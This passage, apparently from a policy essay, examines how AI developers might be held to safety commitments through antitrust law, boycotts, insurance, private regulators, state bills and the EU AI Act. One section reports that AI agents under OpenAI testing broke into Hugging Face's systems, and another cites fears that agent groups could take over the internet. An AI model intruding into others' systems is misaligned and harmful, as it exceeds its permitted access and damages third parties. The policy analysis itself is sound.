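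Within days of Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow development. They claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. It cites Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

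The case was still at an early stage in late October. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI was trying to separate from the other companies and move its part of the dispute to arbitration. Whatever the court decides, a company's lawyers now have a reason to keep it from making joint promises with its rivals.

Officials have been sceptical about a special exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the big companies from new competitors (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of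 the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Kanter may well be right about sharing technical warnings. In a 2014 policy statement, the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies can usually exchange information about cyber threats without breaking the law. But according to Mondaq, that statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. So two companies that warn each other about a dangerous flaw run a fairly low legal risk. The risk is greater if they agree to delay their next models by three months, and probably greater still if they also agree to boycott a third company that refuses to wait.

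### When the victim is another AI company

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

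The victim therefore noticed the wrong, but the wrongdoer identified itself. Icelandic law gave killers a reason to own up by treating a concealed killing as murder. OpenAI also had reasons to admit the attack, since investigators might have traced it to the company anyway and a cover-up could have hurt its reputation more. A company that expected nobody to trace the attack would have had less reason to come forward.

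OpenAI investigated its own conduct, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on 26 August. They made it harder for OpenAI to control the story, but they had no power to impose a penalty.

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause was a real loss for OpenAI, but a voluntary one, and it did nothing for Hugging Face except perhaps make another attack less likely. The FTC has since been investigating several AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. The firm's summary of the official response mentions no payment to Hugging Face, although the two companies could have settled privately.

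Other developers did not respond with a boycott. Amodei wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if this one had happened to it. That response is generous to a rival and may be the most useful one for learning from mistakes, but companies that have all had such incidents are in a poor position to punish one another for them.

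### When leading is worth more than a good name

The honesty condition helps explain why these promises might fail in a close race. Suppose a developer's good name is worth 90 to it in future recruits and customers. It will run a safety test that costs it 40 in lost sales, provided others would find out if it didn't. But if skipping the test would win it a lasting lead worth 400, the threat of losing its good name is far too weak to deter it.

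The threat of a boycott may be even weaker, because a boycott will not last long if everyone soon needs the leading developer's product. Similarly, when force is highly decisive, one victory makes the winner harder to discipline afterwards.

The New Indian Express describes a model of such a race between two players, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The result depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and whether the prize exists at all. Four situations can follow:

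| Situation | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will not |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other tries to overtake it |

Inspectors would help most in the Trust situation, because each side could check that the other had paused. They would do little in Preemption, where a company would keep racing even if it knew its rival had stopped. According to the column, Amodei's proposal assumes Subversion, with China trying to catch up. The column also quotes Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins", a belief that leaves very little room for agreement.

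Anthropic's conduct since September suggests that a developer gives up a lot by acting alone. Infobae noted that the only step the company took by itself in September was to let others watch it, while slowing down depended on its rivals. In November the company adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference is probably a fair sign of how long the company thinks it can wait when its competitors don't have to.

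Anthropic was also still releasing powerful models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI say they intend to slow development rather than stop it.

If one company refuses to cooperate, the most effective private sanction would probably come from a supplier. A developer that cannot buy advanced chips will struggle to train a leading model, and Nvidia, the main seller of those chips, signed the accord. But the accord has no provision for Nvidia to turn away a careless customer, and the company would lose money by doing so.

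The losses may also be too large for anyone to repay. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so it has no financial reason to care whether it causes $100 billion or $300 billion in damage. Most of the victims would be outsiders who had no bargain with the company to withdraw from.

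Insurers could help with smaller losses. An insurer that has to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the company first and to charge careless companies more. But an insurer that covers only the first 5 billion of a 300 billion loss has little financial reason to care about the rest. It would also have to set a price for disasters that have never happened.

### Private inspectors backed by law

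Some proposals try to keep the expertise of private inspectors while giving the state the job of making developers cooperate. Gillian Hadfield, who also helped to devise the model of boycotts, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident.
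2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that result.
3. Every developer must choose one of them, pay for its services and follow its rules.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods of inspection.
5. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of a regulator that fails.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for a technology that changes so quickly, while private regulators could hire experts and adapt. But developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. A market with few developers could have the same problem. If five developers share three regulators, the average regulator loses 60% of its income when one developer leaves. The design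 therefore relies heavily on the last step, which requires officials who can recognise bad regulation.

Under an early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, a developer could have asked a private body approved by the state to certify its models. Certification would have given the developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Supporters hoped this would encourage companies to meet high standards without a large new agency. Critics objected that it might protect companies from their victims before anyone knew whether the certificates were reliable. This objection is serious because a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can make a developer pay.

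Illinois's SB 315 takes the simpler approach of requiring independent audits. A company can't opt out of a law when an audit becomes inconvenient, as it could leave a voluntary accord. The quality of the audit still depends on who chooses the auditor and how much the auditor is allowed to see.

The European Union relies more directly on public power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

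| Arrangement | Who inspects the developer | Why the developer would comply |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor that it hires | It has promised to |
| Regulatory markets | A licensed private regulator that it chooses | The law would require it to have one |
| SB 813 (early form) | A private body approved by the state | It would gain some protection from lawsuits |
| SB 315 | An independent auditor | State law requires it |
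| EU AI Act | The European Commission | It could face a fine or lose access to the market |

For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the largest fine under the 3% rule would be €900 million. That is enough to deter it from skipping a €100 million test if it expects the Commission to find out, but it may not deter a company that expects to gain a lead worth €5 billion. Losing access to the European market could matter more, as a ban from the Champagne fairs did to a medieval merchant. At the fairs, too, the threat came from public officials.

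The American developers increasingly say they want compulsory rules. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments should require companies to test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators and report incidents. It argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". In November, Amodei added that the government might have the power to block the training or release of a model. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits that would require a company to prove its safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability.

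David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. This is a good objection to applying the same rules to everyone, but a much weaker one if the rules cover only the most powerful models. Ya Libnan adds that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

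Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a pause or a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

The Trump administration has so far preferred what the president calls self-policing. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report is therefore due by about the beginning of February 2027, just after the accord's last deadlines. Democrats will by then have taken control of both houses of Congress, which Parekh notes will happen in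 January.
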